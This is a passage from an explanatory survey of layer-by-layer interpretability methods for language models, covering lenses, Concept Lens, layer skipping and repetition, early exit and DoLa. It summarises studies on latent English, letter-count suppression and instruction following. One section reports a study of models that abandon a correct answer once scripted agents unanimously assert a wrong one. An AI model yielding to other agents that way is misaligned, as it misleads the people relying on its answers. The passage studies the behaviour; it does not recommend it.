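relevance(token) = P(token | prompt, earlier words, state)
                 − P(token | prompt, earlier words)
```

Suppose the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". If "Mount" has a probability of 60% with the state and 1% without it, its relevance is 0.59. If "attraction" has a probability of 80% with the state and 78% without it, its relevance is only 0.02, because the word is already likely after "tourist". The measure can understate the state's role, since "Everest" is likely after "Mount" even without the state.

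A researcher can also keep the target prompt and replace the original state with a control. A state from an unrelated text, taken at the same depth, shows what the model writes when the input is realistic but lacks the relevant content. A random vector of the same length shows what it writes without any content. If the original answer still appears with either control, it is poor evidence about the original state. For a two-choice test such as TextWorld, the best control is a pair of texts that differ only in the object's condition, because the answer should change when the state does. Controls should also get as many attempts as the real state. In the two-step test, an unrelated state would have had 1,600 chances to produce the right name.

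Goswami and Bompilwar suggest inserting the state into several target models. If the resulting descriptions agree, they are less likely to reflect a quirk of one model, but models trained on similar text can produce the same guesses.

### Reading concepts longer than one token

The lenses avoid some of these problems because they don't generate text, but they score only single tokens. A high rank for "black" could reflect "black hole" or "black coffee". In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) read a concept through a set of tokens rather than just its name, which helps if the researcher already has the concept in mind.

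Template Lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced alongside the J-lens, builds a vector in advance for every phrase on a fixed list. It can then score each phrase against a state, but it misses any concept that isn't on the list. Concept Lens, by Gong and colleagues, creates a new list for each state.

Their main example is a prompt that asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated concept is "black hole". At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth. Concept Lens then works as follows:

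1. **Propose phrases.** It takes tokens from several parts of the J-lens ranking. For each one, it shows the model the original prompt and asks it to complete a concept that begins with that token.
2. **Derive a vector for each phrase.** It asks the model to remember the phrase, followed by the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." It collects the states from that unrelated sentence and subtracts the usual state at each position, which leaves the effect of the phrase.
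3. **Match the layers.** If the vector comes from another layer, it finds a vector at the layer of interest that has nearly the same effect under the J-lens.
4. **Score the phrases.** It passes the vector and the original state through the J-lens and compares their directions.

The derived vector v_C is a weighted average over the positions t in the unrelated sentence:

```
v_C   = Σ_t α_t · (h_t − μ_t)
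score = constant · unit(Norm(J_l · v_C)) · Norm(J_l · h_l)
```

The weights α_t are positive and add up to one, μ_t is the usual state at position t, and "unit" scales a vector to length one. If J_l leaves vectors unchanged and the original state is (3, 4), a phrase with the vector (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the state, and one with the vector (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.6. The same rule scores single tokens, so phrases and tokens can be ranked together. A phrase's score doesn't depend on how readily the model generated it in the first step.

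To check the derived vectors, Gong and colleagues took 500 words that are single tokens, such as "airport", and split each into two pieces. The vector derived from the pieces was closest to the correct word's J-lens direction in 98.0–99.8% of cases. Using the first piece alone or the average of both succeeded in at most 66.8%.

The main test used 2,400 fill-in questions and five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each question depends on an unstated concept of two to four tokens. Rank@10 is the share of questions for which this concept appears among the ten highest-scoring entries at any layer in a middle range chosen beforehand. The table gives averages over the five models.

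| Method | Target among the candidates | Rank@10 | Rank@10 with the target added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template Lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

Template Lens's list of 38,400 concepts contained only 25.7% of the targets, so no scoring rule could have raised its Rank@10 above that. Each of the three methods ranked the target in the top ten 84–88% of the time when its candidates included it. Most of Concept Lens's lead in the full test therefore came from including the target among its candidates more often. The last column, where every method had the target as a candidate for every question, suggests that Concept Lens also scores candidates better.

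In the first step, the answer can also come from outside the state, because the model has the original question while it proposes phrases and can solve it again. Given the question and the correct first token, it completed the concept in 89.9% of cases. The scoring step therefore has to show that the phrase also fits the state. Randomly reordering the entries gave a Rank@10 below 0.1%, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the result. When Gong and colleagues kept the candidates and their vectors fixed and changed only the state, the ranking shifted towards the concept for the new state.

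They also replaced one question's concept with another inside the model. In 15.7–59.4% of trials, depending on the model and the lens, the new answer entered the top ten and the old one left it. With random vectors, this happened in at most 1.6% of trials. The vectors can therefore influence the model's answers, although the researchers supplied the correct concepts for this test. A missing concept is harder to interpret, because the model may have answered without representing the concept the question implies.

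In a few selected examples, Concept Lens distinguished inputs that led to the same answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to both a consistent puzzle and a contradictory one, but the readout favoured "youngest person" for the first and "contradiction between the statements" for the second.

### Explainers trained for the task

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders are trained to produce better descriptions. A natural language autoencoder learns to write descriptions from which it can reconstruct the state, while an activation oracle learns to answer questions about the state. Training can teach an explainer to read unfamiliar depths and lengths, including layers where the logit lens fails, as in *The Model Organism Lottery*. But training can take a lot of computing time. Gong and colleagues estimate that Oracle Lens, another trained explainer, takes 2,000–4,000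 hours on an A100 graphics card for one layer, whereas adapting Concept Lens to a model that already has a J-lens or R-lens can take 0.1 hours. Training can also lead an explainer to make things up, because it learns which answers are usually right for a certain kind of text and may add them when the state doesn't contain them. Reconstruction is a partial check, since a description that omits important content should give a poor copy of the state, but it can miss a false detail that barely affects the copy. Good auditing scores don't rule out such details in a particular description, so trained explainers need the same controls with unrelated and random states.

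## Skipping, repeating and reordering whole layers

A researcher can also leave the output head where it is and skip, repeat or reorder whole blocks.

### What a block receives when the order changes

If B_l(h) is the combined update that the attention module and MLP of block l add to a state h, skipping and swapping look like this:

```
normal:        h_l = h_{l-1} + B_l(h_{l-1})       then  h_{l+1} = h_l + B_{l+1}(h_l)
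skip block l:                                           h_{l+1} = h_{l-1} + B_{l+1}(h_{l-1})
swap the two:  g = h_{l-1} + B_{l+1}(h_{l-1})     then  h_{l+1} = g + B_l(g)
```

Because of the residual connection, skipping a block removes its update but keeps everything earlier blocks added. A moved block still adds an update, but computes it from a state it would not normally receive. In both cases, all later blocks receive altered states.

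In the toy model, suppose the state is (3, 4) and two blocks remain. Block A adds (5, 0) to any state. Block B adds (0, 3), but only if the first coordinate is larger than the second.

| Order | Final state | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B (normal) | (8, 7) | 52.0% |
| B only | (3, 4) | 41.9% |
| B, then A | (8, 4) | 63.5% |
| A, A, then B | (13, 7) | 62.3% |
| A and B in parallel, outputs averaged | (5.5, 4) | 56.3% |

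Skipping A removes the contributions of both A and B, because B then adds nothing. Swapping them removes only B's contribution. "Paris" stays ahead of "London" in every row except the one where A is skipped, so checking only the top token would miss most of these changes.

### The 2024 experiments

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rearranged the blocks of existing models, mainly Llama 2 7B (32 blocks) and BERT-Large (24 blocks). They tested Llama 2 on science questions (ARC), common sense (HellaSwag and WinoGrande), school maths problems (GSM8K) and word prediction (LAMBADA). They did not retrain Llama 2, but the standard test for BERT includes some fine-tuning, so BERT had a chance to adapt.

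On LAMBADA, skipping one middle block of Llama 2, or swapping it with its neighbour, did little damage, while skipping an early block was catastrophic. The researchers then changed a whole group of middle blocks at once and made the group larger step by step. From least to most harmful, the changes were roughly:

1. Running the blocks in parallel on the same input, averaging their outputs, and doing this three times in a row
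2. Running them in random order (the average of ten shuffles)
3. Running them in reverse order
4. Running them in parallel once
5. Skipping them
6. Replacing each of them with a copy of the centre block

Repeating the parallel step helps partly because averaging shrinks the blocks' updates. Each block outputs its input plus an update, so averaging the outputs of M blocks keeps the input whole but divides every update by M. About M passes would restore the updates to full size, which fits the finding that the best number of passes was roughly proportional to the number of parallel blocks. Sun and colleagues suggest that repetition also helps because some blocks contribute only after others have written something. In the toy model, a second parallel pass shows both effects by turning (5.5, 4) into (8, 5.5), which includes A's full update and half of B's.

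Replacing blocks with copies of the centre block did more harm than removing them. The hidden states drifted further apart with each copy, and their variance grew sharply in the last two layers. Repeatedly adding the same block's update seems to push the state outside the range that later blocks can handle.

The pattern was similar in Mistral 7B, but Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in order. Skipping the same share of blocks had similar effects on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

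In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) made smaller changes to more models. They deleted each block in turn and swapped each pair of neighbours in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, then tested the results on a million tokens. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. This range must leave out the worst cases, because deleting or moving the first block was catastrophic and made the predictions very uncertain. Swapping the last two blocks did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

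Each deletion had a matching swap. For example, the order 1-2-4-5 was compared with 1-2-4-3-5, so the only difference was whether block 3 ran late or not at all. In the middle of the network, running a block late did less harm than skipping it, which suggests that a block can still contribute something useful when it runs out of order.

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues had reported an even milder effect from deleting a block. Only the first block was crucial, and removing any other barely raised perplexity. This doesn't contradict the lower accuracy that Lad and colleagues measured, because perplexity can stay nearly the same while the top token changes at some positions.

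### Which tasks suffer most

In the Llama 2 experiments, scores fell fastest on GSM8K and ARC. Running the middle blocks in parallel lowered scores steeply on GSM8K and gradually on every other benchmark. Sun and colleagues conclude that mathematical and reasoning tasks depend more on the order of the blocks than common-sense tasks do.

The example is a question about the cost of three sets of clothes. The altered model set up the right calculations but got 50.50 for 16.50 × 3 and 142 for 42 × 3. Its total, 192.50, is the sum of only those two amounts, so it also left out the second item.

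The test format may explain part of the difference. In GSM8K the model has to write out a solution, and one wrong token can spoil it. If an altered model gets each token right 99% of the time, it will write a flawless 100-token solution only 37% of the time. A multiple-choice benchmark can compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers, which gives errors much less chance to build up.

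*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on MMLU with layers removed, and found that the effect depended on the scoring method. When the score came from the probabilities of the answers, performance fell mainly when the earliest layers were removed. When the model had to generate its answer, performance also fell sharply when middle or deep layers were removed. The paper takes this as evidence that multi-step reasoning needs the whole network. But the benchmark was the same in both cases, so the scoring method alone can make the middle layers look expendable.

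It is also unclear whether factual recall survives better than reasoning. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) removed up to half of the layers from some open models with little loss on common question-answering benchmarks. They chose the layers by similarity and repaired the damage with a little fine-tuning, so this result is weaker evidence about unmodified models. Kim and colleagues (2024), whose work Sun and colleagues review, found that their shortened models were worse at factual questions and long answers even after retraining.

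### Repeating blocks in newer models

Recent experiments mostly keep every block and run some of them more than once. In the blog post *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, dnhkng reports that duplicating seven middle blocks of Qwen2-72B in 2024, without further training, produced the top model on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. However, the ranking doesn't show how much of the score came from the duplication.

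Later tests by Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, were less encouraging. The researchers ran every possible group of neighbouring blocks in Gemma 2 2B three times. Repeating any group lowered accuracy on WinoGrande, in some cases almost to chance. Averaging the state after each pass with the earlier states prevented this and gave small gains, such as from 68.75% to 69.53%. But nearly all the gains were smaller than the reported margins of error, and the researchers had used WinoGrande to choose the blocks. Random noise of the same size did worse than the repeated blocks, which suggests that the extra passes do more than disturb the state. Results for Llama 3 8B were mixed.

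Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, reduce the size of each update instead. If F(x) is the total update from the repeated blocks and K is the number of passes, the two methods are:

```
plain repetition:   x ← x + F(x)        K times
damped repetition:  x ← x + F(x) / K    K times
```

Two normal passes through block A turn the toy state (3, 4) into (13, 4), while two damped passes turn it into (8, 4), the same result as one normal pass. Repeating a block with damping therefore gives a different result from running it once only if the block computes a different update when part of its first update is already in the state.

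Running four middle blocks of Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct four times without damping raised perplexity on LAMBADA from about 13 to 1,054. Damped repetition raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 57.1% to 59.8%. Of 45 combinations of model and benchmark, 27 improved by more than 0.3 percentage points, 12 changed by less and six got worse.

In their appendix, Chen and colleagues describe a search over about 720 combinations of test and setting and give the best setting found for each test, although they say they used one recipe without tuning it for each test. Some of the gains may therefore be due to luck. With settings fixed in advance, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct gained 1.14 points on one benchmark and lost 1.51 on another.

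Their explanation is that a block takes one large step along a smooth path, and several small steps follow that path more accurately. Their own results count against this, because more accurate numerical methods for following such a path scored 0.65 to 0.92 points lower than simple damping. Training also fitted the later blocks to the result of the single large step, so they wouldn't necessarily work better with a more accurate one.

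In mixture-of-experts models, repeating layers can also change which MLPs process a token, because each pass selects them again based on a slightly different state. In these models, repeating each block before moving to the next usually worked better than repeating the whole group.

Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) independently tested layer repetition on a larger model and found no clear benefit. In *There Is No Free Loop*, they repeated part of Qwen3-8B so that each token went through 45 blocks instead of 36. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, but neither change was statistically significant. The unmodified Qwen3-14B scored 80.2% on MATH-500 and took about a third longer than the altered 8B model.

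They also trained models of three sizes to use the extra passes and compared each with a copy trained identically but without them. Only the smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, clearly benefited, improving from 44.2% to 48.3%. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports more consistent gains from extra passes through middle blocks, but in models that had layers added during training and then learned to repeat some of them.

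The best order may also depend on the question. Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, searched for a separate sequence of skipped and repeated layers for each input, and report that this can give a better model with fewer layers. But *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) notes that the search used the correct answer. If ten altered orders each picked one of four options at random, at least one would be right 94% of the time. The search shows that a successful order exists, but someone using the model would have to find it without knowing the answer. Later methods train a separate predictor to choose the order.

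### Why survival doesn't prove a shared representation

Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation, meaning that the same directions stand for the same content throughout. They base this on two results: skipping or swapping middle layers does only mild damage, and the hidden states of those layers have high cosine similarity. Both results have other possible explanations.

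A model can still work well with one block skipped because a single block changes the state very little. In the earlier example of 45 blocks that each rotate the state by two degrees, skipping one puts the next block's input off by only two degrees. The model would probably still work well, even though the directions before the first block and after the last are perpendicular. Good performance after single skips is therefore evidence that neighbouring layers are similar, but not that distant ones are.

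High cosine similarity between layers' hidden states is also weak evidence. In Llama 2 7B, a few token positions have massive activations that persist through nearly all the layers Sun and colleagues identify as the middle. At those positions, the massive activations alone could make the cosine similarity high.

Other blocks may also make up for a missing one. Lad and colleagues suggest that residual connections let training build many short paths through the network, so no single path is essential. Several blocks may do the same job, or later blocks may compensate through self-repair. GPT-2's extra robustness may come from dropout in training, or from fewer parameters per block, so that each deletion removes less.

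The results for altered orders are better evidence. If a misplaced block couldn't use its input at all, its update would probably be mostly noise, and skipping the block should do less harm than moving it. But a block may also add a similar vector whatever its input, and later blocks may depend on that vector. Lad and colleagues compared swaps with deletions that set the block's update to zero, so their experiment can't show whether the misplaced block uses its input or just adds its usual vector. Replacing the update with its average over many texts would separate these explanations, because the misplaced block would then have to do less harm than a constant vector.

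The outer layers may be fragile for reasons other than using a separate representation. Lad and colleagues treat the first block as an extension of the embedding. In Llama 2 7B, skipping the early layer where massive activations appear could also remove the attention sink that later heads use. If the last block is changed, no later block can compensate.

The tuned lens gives more direct evidence, because its corrections transferred well only between similar layers. Together with the results from running layers in altered orders, this suggests that the middle layers have much in common, but that the directions they use still change gradually from layer to layer.

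### Early exit and LayerSkip

In early exit, the program stops after block l and uses the logit lens readout as the model's output. The chosen token becomes part of the text, so a misleading readout causes an error in the output. A token that exits early also leaves no keys and values in the later blocks, so the program has to compute them if a later token needs the full network.

Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues train a model for this in *LayerSkip* (2024). During training, they randomly skip blocks, later ones more often than earlier ones. They also apply the same output head to the states after earlier layers and include the resulting errors in the training loss. In outline, with p_l as the distribution that the head gives at layer l:

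```
loss = Σ_l weight_l · ( −log p_l(correct next token) )
```

LayerSkip trains a model on a weighted sum of the losses from applying the output head after different blocks, whereas ordinary training uses only the loss after the last block. The added losses train the early blocks to produce states from which the head can predict the next token. The head is no longer running out of order when it reads these states, because it was trained on them.

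If "red" appears early in a readout of a LayerSkip model, it may be because training rewarded the early layers for producing the final answer. Its early appearance therefore doesn't show that an ordinary model would reach "red" at the same depth.

LayerSkip also uses a model's later layers to correct wrong early predictions. The earlier layers draft several tokens, which the later layers then check. This method, called self-speculative decoding, made generation up to 2.16 times faster for summarising news articles and 1.82 times faster for writing code.

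### Contrasting early and late readouts

*DoLa* (2023) uses an early readout to change the final prediction instead of replacing it. At each step, the method subtracts an early layer's log-probability for each token from the final layer's:

```
score(token) = log p_L(token) − log p_l(token)
```

The idea is that early layers mostly supply general knowledge of language and later layers add facts, so the tokens whose probability rises most from early to later layers should be more factual. In the toy model, "Paris" rises from 41.9% to 63.5% and gets a score of 0.42, while "London" falls from 55.6% to 33.8% and gets −0.50.

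But "the" also gets a positive score, 0.08, because its probability rises from 2.5% to 2.7%. Applying softmax to the three scores would give "the" a probability of 34%. Easy predictions, by contrast, score too low. A token with a probability of 99% at both layers scores zero, while one that rises from 0.1% to 0.5% scores 1.61.

DoLa therefore restricts the model's choice to tokens that are already likely at the final layer. For example, if a token needed at least a tenth of the top token's probability, "the" would drop out, leaving "Paris" with 71% and "London" with 29%. The method also needs a repetition penalty because the contrast sometimes makes the model repeat earlier sentences, especially in long answers.

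DoLa's subtraction relies on the early readout being a fair measure of what the early layers contribute. If the output head favours certain tokens at that layer regardless of the text, DoLa lowers those tokens' scores in the final prediction for a reason unrelated to facts.

### Mistakes in code that calls blocks directly

Libraries let a researcher call a block like any other function. In TransformerLens, this code runs the smallest GPT-2 with its sixth and seventh blocks swapped:

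```
h = model.embed(tokens) + model.pos_embed(tokens)
for i in [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11]:
    h = model.blocks[i](h)
logits = model.unembed(model.ln_final(h))
```

A good first check is to run the layers in their normal order, which should reproduce the model's own logits. This catches most errors in the loop that runs them.

A block may need other inputs besides the state. Hugging Face's version of Llama handles position inside the attention modules. The model computes the position information once and passes it to every block, so code that calls a block alone has to supply it. Leaving it out usually causes an error. If the code gives the fiftieth token the position of the first, it runs without an error, but the attention module computes the wrong distances to earlier tokens.

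The attention mask, which stops each position from using information from later ones, can also be missing. Some implementations apply it automatically, but others let every position attend to the whole text unless the caller supplies a mask. Without the mask, the output looks normal but contains information from later tokens. One test is to change the last token of the prompt and check that the states at all earlier positions stay the same.

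Repeating a block causes problems with the cache, where a model stores keys and values to avoid recomputing them for every new token. According to Chen and colleagues, Hugging Face's standard cache always adds a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. If a block runs three times on one token, the cache gets three entries for that token, and later tokens attend to all of them as if the text contained extra words.

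They solve this by recording the length of the cache before each pass, cutting it back to that length afterwards and running the blocks once more to store a single entry. Storing no entries for the repeated blocks is much worse, and lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on a programming benchmark from 61.6% to 38.2%. For short experiments, it is simpler to turn the cache off and recompute the whole text at every step.

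Hooks also run every time a block does. A hook that saves states will save an extra one for each repetition, which shifts every later entry in the list and assigns states to the wrong layers. Storing the block number and pass number with each state prevents this. A hook that adds a vector will add it again on each pass unless it checks the pass number first. A hook that calls its own block will trigger itself repeatedly until the program crashes.

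## What layer-by-layer readouts have shown

Researchers have used layer-by-layer readouts to study which language a model uses internally, whether it computes answers that it doesn't output, and what the early layers contribute. Most of the results have a second plausible explanation, which is often that they reflect how the lens works rather than what the model does.

### English words in the middle layers

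When Llama 2 translates the French word "fleur" into Chinese, the logit lens shows the English word "flower" in the middle layers and the correct 花 only near the end. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested how regular this pattern is in the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of the model. Llama 2's training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese.

The experiment used 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so that the probability of each version could be read directly. The models had to translate a word into Chinese, repeat a Chinese word or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither version had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply and fell again, while the Chinese word's probability overtook it and peaked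 in the last five layers.

Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because training it to match the final prediction would make it turn an internal "flower" into 花, which would hide the English word.

A popular interpretation is that the model thinks in English and translates at the last moment. Wendler and colleagues prefer another one, in which the middle layers represent a concept that belongs to no language but happens to lie closest to the English word. To support this, they measured how much of a state's direction concerns tokens at all, which they call token energy:

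```
E(h)² = average squared cosine between h and the rows of W_U
        ÷ average squared cosine between the rows themselves
```

A typical token's own direction would score about 100%. The 70B model has 80 layers. English dominated the readout from layer 41, but the states scored around 20% until layer 70. The score then rose to 30% as Chinese replaced English as the dominant language. So the lens was using a small part of the state when it gave English words a high probability.

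This is possible because softmax depends only on differences between logits. Suppose the concept of a flower adds 10 to the logits of both "flower" and 花, and a slight lean towards English adds 3 more to "flower". Then "flower" gets 95% of the probability shared by the two words, even though most of its logit comes from the concept and not from the lean towards English.

The repetition task also fits this interpretation better. Copying a word requires no translation, yet the English version still appeared first for German, French and Russian words. For Chinese words, each of which was a single token, the Chinese and English versions rose in probability together. Only 13% of the Russian words were single tokens, so the model's vocabulary may partly explain why English appeared first.

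Neither interpretation requires the favoured language to be English. Gurgurov and colleagues cite Zhong and colleagues (2025), who found that Japanese models alternate between English and Japanese depending on the target language. Exchanging the J-lens vectors of English words can also change a model's answers in other languages, but the vector for "flower", for example, may just be a good approximation of the concept.

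A better test would use a property that the English word has and the concept lacks. "Spring" means both a season and a coil, so a model that uses the English word as an intermediate step should sometimes confuse the two when translating between languages that have separate words for them.

Gurgurov and colleagues found a similar pattern in scripts. When Llama 2 13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the Latin fragments "ka", "adu" and "va" appeared in layers 20 to 40 before the Devanagari characters did. They then counted how often a Latin fragment ranked first with a probability above 10% in the last ten layers, and found such fragments for a range of target scripts in every model they tested.

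They also tried to change the script of the output by averaging the states for the same Hindi and Arabic sentences in both scripts and adding the difference between the averages to every layer. This usually worked and largely preserved the meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the outputs of five attention heads from a Devanagari prompt into a Latin-script one made the model write Devanagari every time, provided they did it at every generated token. No small group of heads had a comparable effect in the other direction.

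Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that Latin script is a kind of default, and that models need special components to write any other script. The five heads are good evidence for those components, but these experiments don't test whether the model needs the romanised word to produce the Devanagari one. Vocabularies contain many more fragments in Latin letters than in Devanagari, so a representation of how a word sounds may simply have more Latin tokens near it.

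### Answers that appear and then disappear

Language models are bad at counting letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* claims that this is because the last layers suppress a count the model has already worked out. The models tested came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families and had 2 to 9 billion parameters. The base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with the answers 1, 2 and 3 equally common.

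Even so, probes could recover the correct count from the state at the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy in most layers. They could do so whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. The logit lens then supplied a measure of suppression at each layer:

```
gap = P(answer the model finally gives) − P(correct answer)
```

The gap widened in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final attention module added about 9 percentage points and the final MLP about 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the increase came from the final MLP, which added 7.5 points.

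This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the averages cover only prompts that the model got wrong. On those prompts, the wrong answer has to end up more probable than the correct one. Both probabilities are likely to be close to zero in early layers, so the gap between them must widen somewhere. Suppose the wrong and correct answers start at 1% each and end at 60% and 20%. The gap grows by 40 percentage points, but the correct answer has become twenty times more likely, so nothing has suppressed it in any ordinary sense.

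The count may also never reach the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes were clearly less accurate there than at the word itself. This model nearly always answers "1", possibly because its last layers supply a default answer when they receive too little information about the count.

The best evidence for suppression comes from activation patching. In Qwen2.5-3B, replacing one late attention head's output with its output from a prompt on which the model preferred the correct count made the prediction worse, by 10–15% of the difference between the two prompts. This suggests that the head pushes the prediction away from the correct answer, but it does not show that the last layers routinely override a finished count.

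Sometimes a fall in the readout is what the user asked for. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts with one obvious answer and told it not to use that word. The model still used the word in 44% of samples when it would otherwise have used it at least 80% of the time, and in 5% of samples when that baseline was below 20%.

The model has 28 layers, numbered from 0. The forbidden word's probability stayed near zero up to layer 21, whatever the model went on to do. After that, when the model obeyed, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell. When it disobeyed, the probability kept rising. For the prompts with the most obvious answers, the average final values were:

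| Outcome | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Model obeyed | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Model used the word | 0.94 | 0.86 |

These figures count only the first token of the word. When Rana counted complete words, the instruction lowered the probability by 0.90 in the obedient cases. So more than half of the remaining 0.22 probably belongs to other words that start with the same token.

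On these prompts, direct logit attribution showed that the last layer's MLP added 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit when the model disobeyed and 9.7 when it obeyed. Attention in that layer subtracted 0.8 when the model disobeyed and 1.2 when it obeyed.

Since Rana sorted the prompts by their final answer, the curves had to separate by the last layer. The more interesting claim is that they don't separate before layer 22. The logit lens is weak evidence for this, because it could hardly show a difference while the forbidden word's probability was near zero on every curve. Patching gives independent support. When Rana replaced states with those from the same prompt without the instruction, the word's probability changed only for replacements in late layers, which raised it by up to 0.38 in cases where the model had obeyed.

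So the instruction seems to take effect late, but whether it works could still depend on earlier processing, for instance of the instruction itself. The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this difference in attention doesn't seem to explain the failures.

### Agents that yield to a majority

A model may also change its answer because others disagree. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) studied what remains of the original answer when this happens. In the experiment, a model completes a statement about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Three scripted agents then all say "Rome", and the model answers again. To answer correctly, it needs the intermediate fact that the country is Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions.

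They had first tried to read the model's own answer to a multiple-choice question after a coordinator told it which letter to report, regardless of that answer. At a layer chosen in advance, the model's own letter ranked first in none of 1,000 cases. So they looked instead for the intermediate fact, at the point where the model begins its second answer.

The score is the share of readouts with "Spain" in the top 100 tokens, minus the same share for an unrelated country. The researchers fixed the layers and predictions before collecting the test data. The table shows J-lens scores for models that gave in.

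| Model | Gave in | Score | Score with earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 25% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The model could have inferred Spain from its first answer, "Madrid", which was still in the transcript. For the last column, Ni and Zou replaced that answer with "(answer submitted)", and Spain was still readable in all four models, even in Llama. The two columns cover different sets of questions, though, because hiding the answer changed how often the models gave in (from 8% to 89% for Qwen3.5-4B).

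The hidden-answer test also makes a simpler explanation more likely. The question mentions the Sagrada Familia, so the model may retrieve Spain whenever it reads the question, whatever it then answers. In that case, the readout would show that the model understood the question, not that it privately disagrees. Ni and Zou accept this, and say that "dissent" in their title refers to a premise the model represents, not a belief. The same models also represented Italy, the country behind the majority's answer.

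Adding the J-lens vector for the original country restored the original answer in the two Qwen models. It did not do so in Gemma, although the country was about as readable there as in Qwen3.6-27B. It is therefore hard to infer from the readout alone that the original country still influences the answer.

The results also depend on the lens. In the first three models, the logit lens scored at most 0.06, but this depends on the cut-off of 100 tokens. When Ni and Zou compared ranks without a cut-off, the logit lens favoured the original country about as much as the J-lens did in Qwen3.6-27B, and slightly more in Gemma.

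### Do models guess common words first?

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) argue that predictions in early layers are based on word frequency and that later layers refine them using context. They applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on text from Wikipedia. At Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most common in Wikipedia, compared with about 33% of the model's final predictions. Around 80% of these early top tokens had changed by the last layer.

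A tuned lens could produce this pattern even if the first layer contained no guess for later layers to revise. A lens that got no information from the state could do no better than give every token its average probability, say 5% for "the" and less for everything else. "The" would then rank first at every position, and about 95% of these predictions would change by the last layer.

Unlike the tuned lens, the logit lens gives mostly top tokens from outside the 1,000 most common in early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing in those layers. They are probably right, since tens of thousands of tokens are outside the top 1,000 and a bad readout will often produce one of them, but the logit lens's failure doesn't show that the tuned lens is accurate.

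The tuned lens's average probability for each token matched the model's final average. Training rewards this match, so a lens that learned nothing from the layer's state would also match it. Common tokens dominated the lens's predictions only at early layers, although every layer's lens was trained the same way. This is also expected, because later states give the lens more information.

In the third, more convincing check, they retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers. But the other common words kept their full weight. Cancedda found a direction in Llama 2 13B's unembedding matrix that closely follows token frequency. If Pythia has a similar direction, raising the scores of the other common words could also raise the score of "the".

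The same problem affects the finding that easy words need fewer layers. On average, words such as "the" and "a" first reached the top rank around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. If early readouts nearly always show common words, then common words will seem to need fewer layers whatever the model is doing.

Their results on facts are harder to explain this way. When Pythia gave a correct three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. "City" is not among the ten most common tokens, but it is easy to predict after "New York".

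*Darkness Visible* (2026), a study of a 12-layer model, has similar examples. When the previous word was "Abraham", "Lincoln" was the top token after the first block. In a prompt about the speed of light, "second" became the top token only after the last block. A content word can therefore appear early if the previous word is enough to predict it. How early a word appears may depend more on how much context is needed to predict it than on what kind of word it is.

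That study also measured how often the top token was correct, over 204,800 tokens:

| After block | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Both lenses show accuracy rising slowly at first and much faster in the second half, so this pattern doesn't depend on which lens is used.

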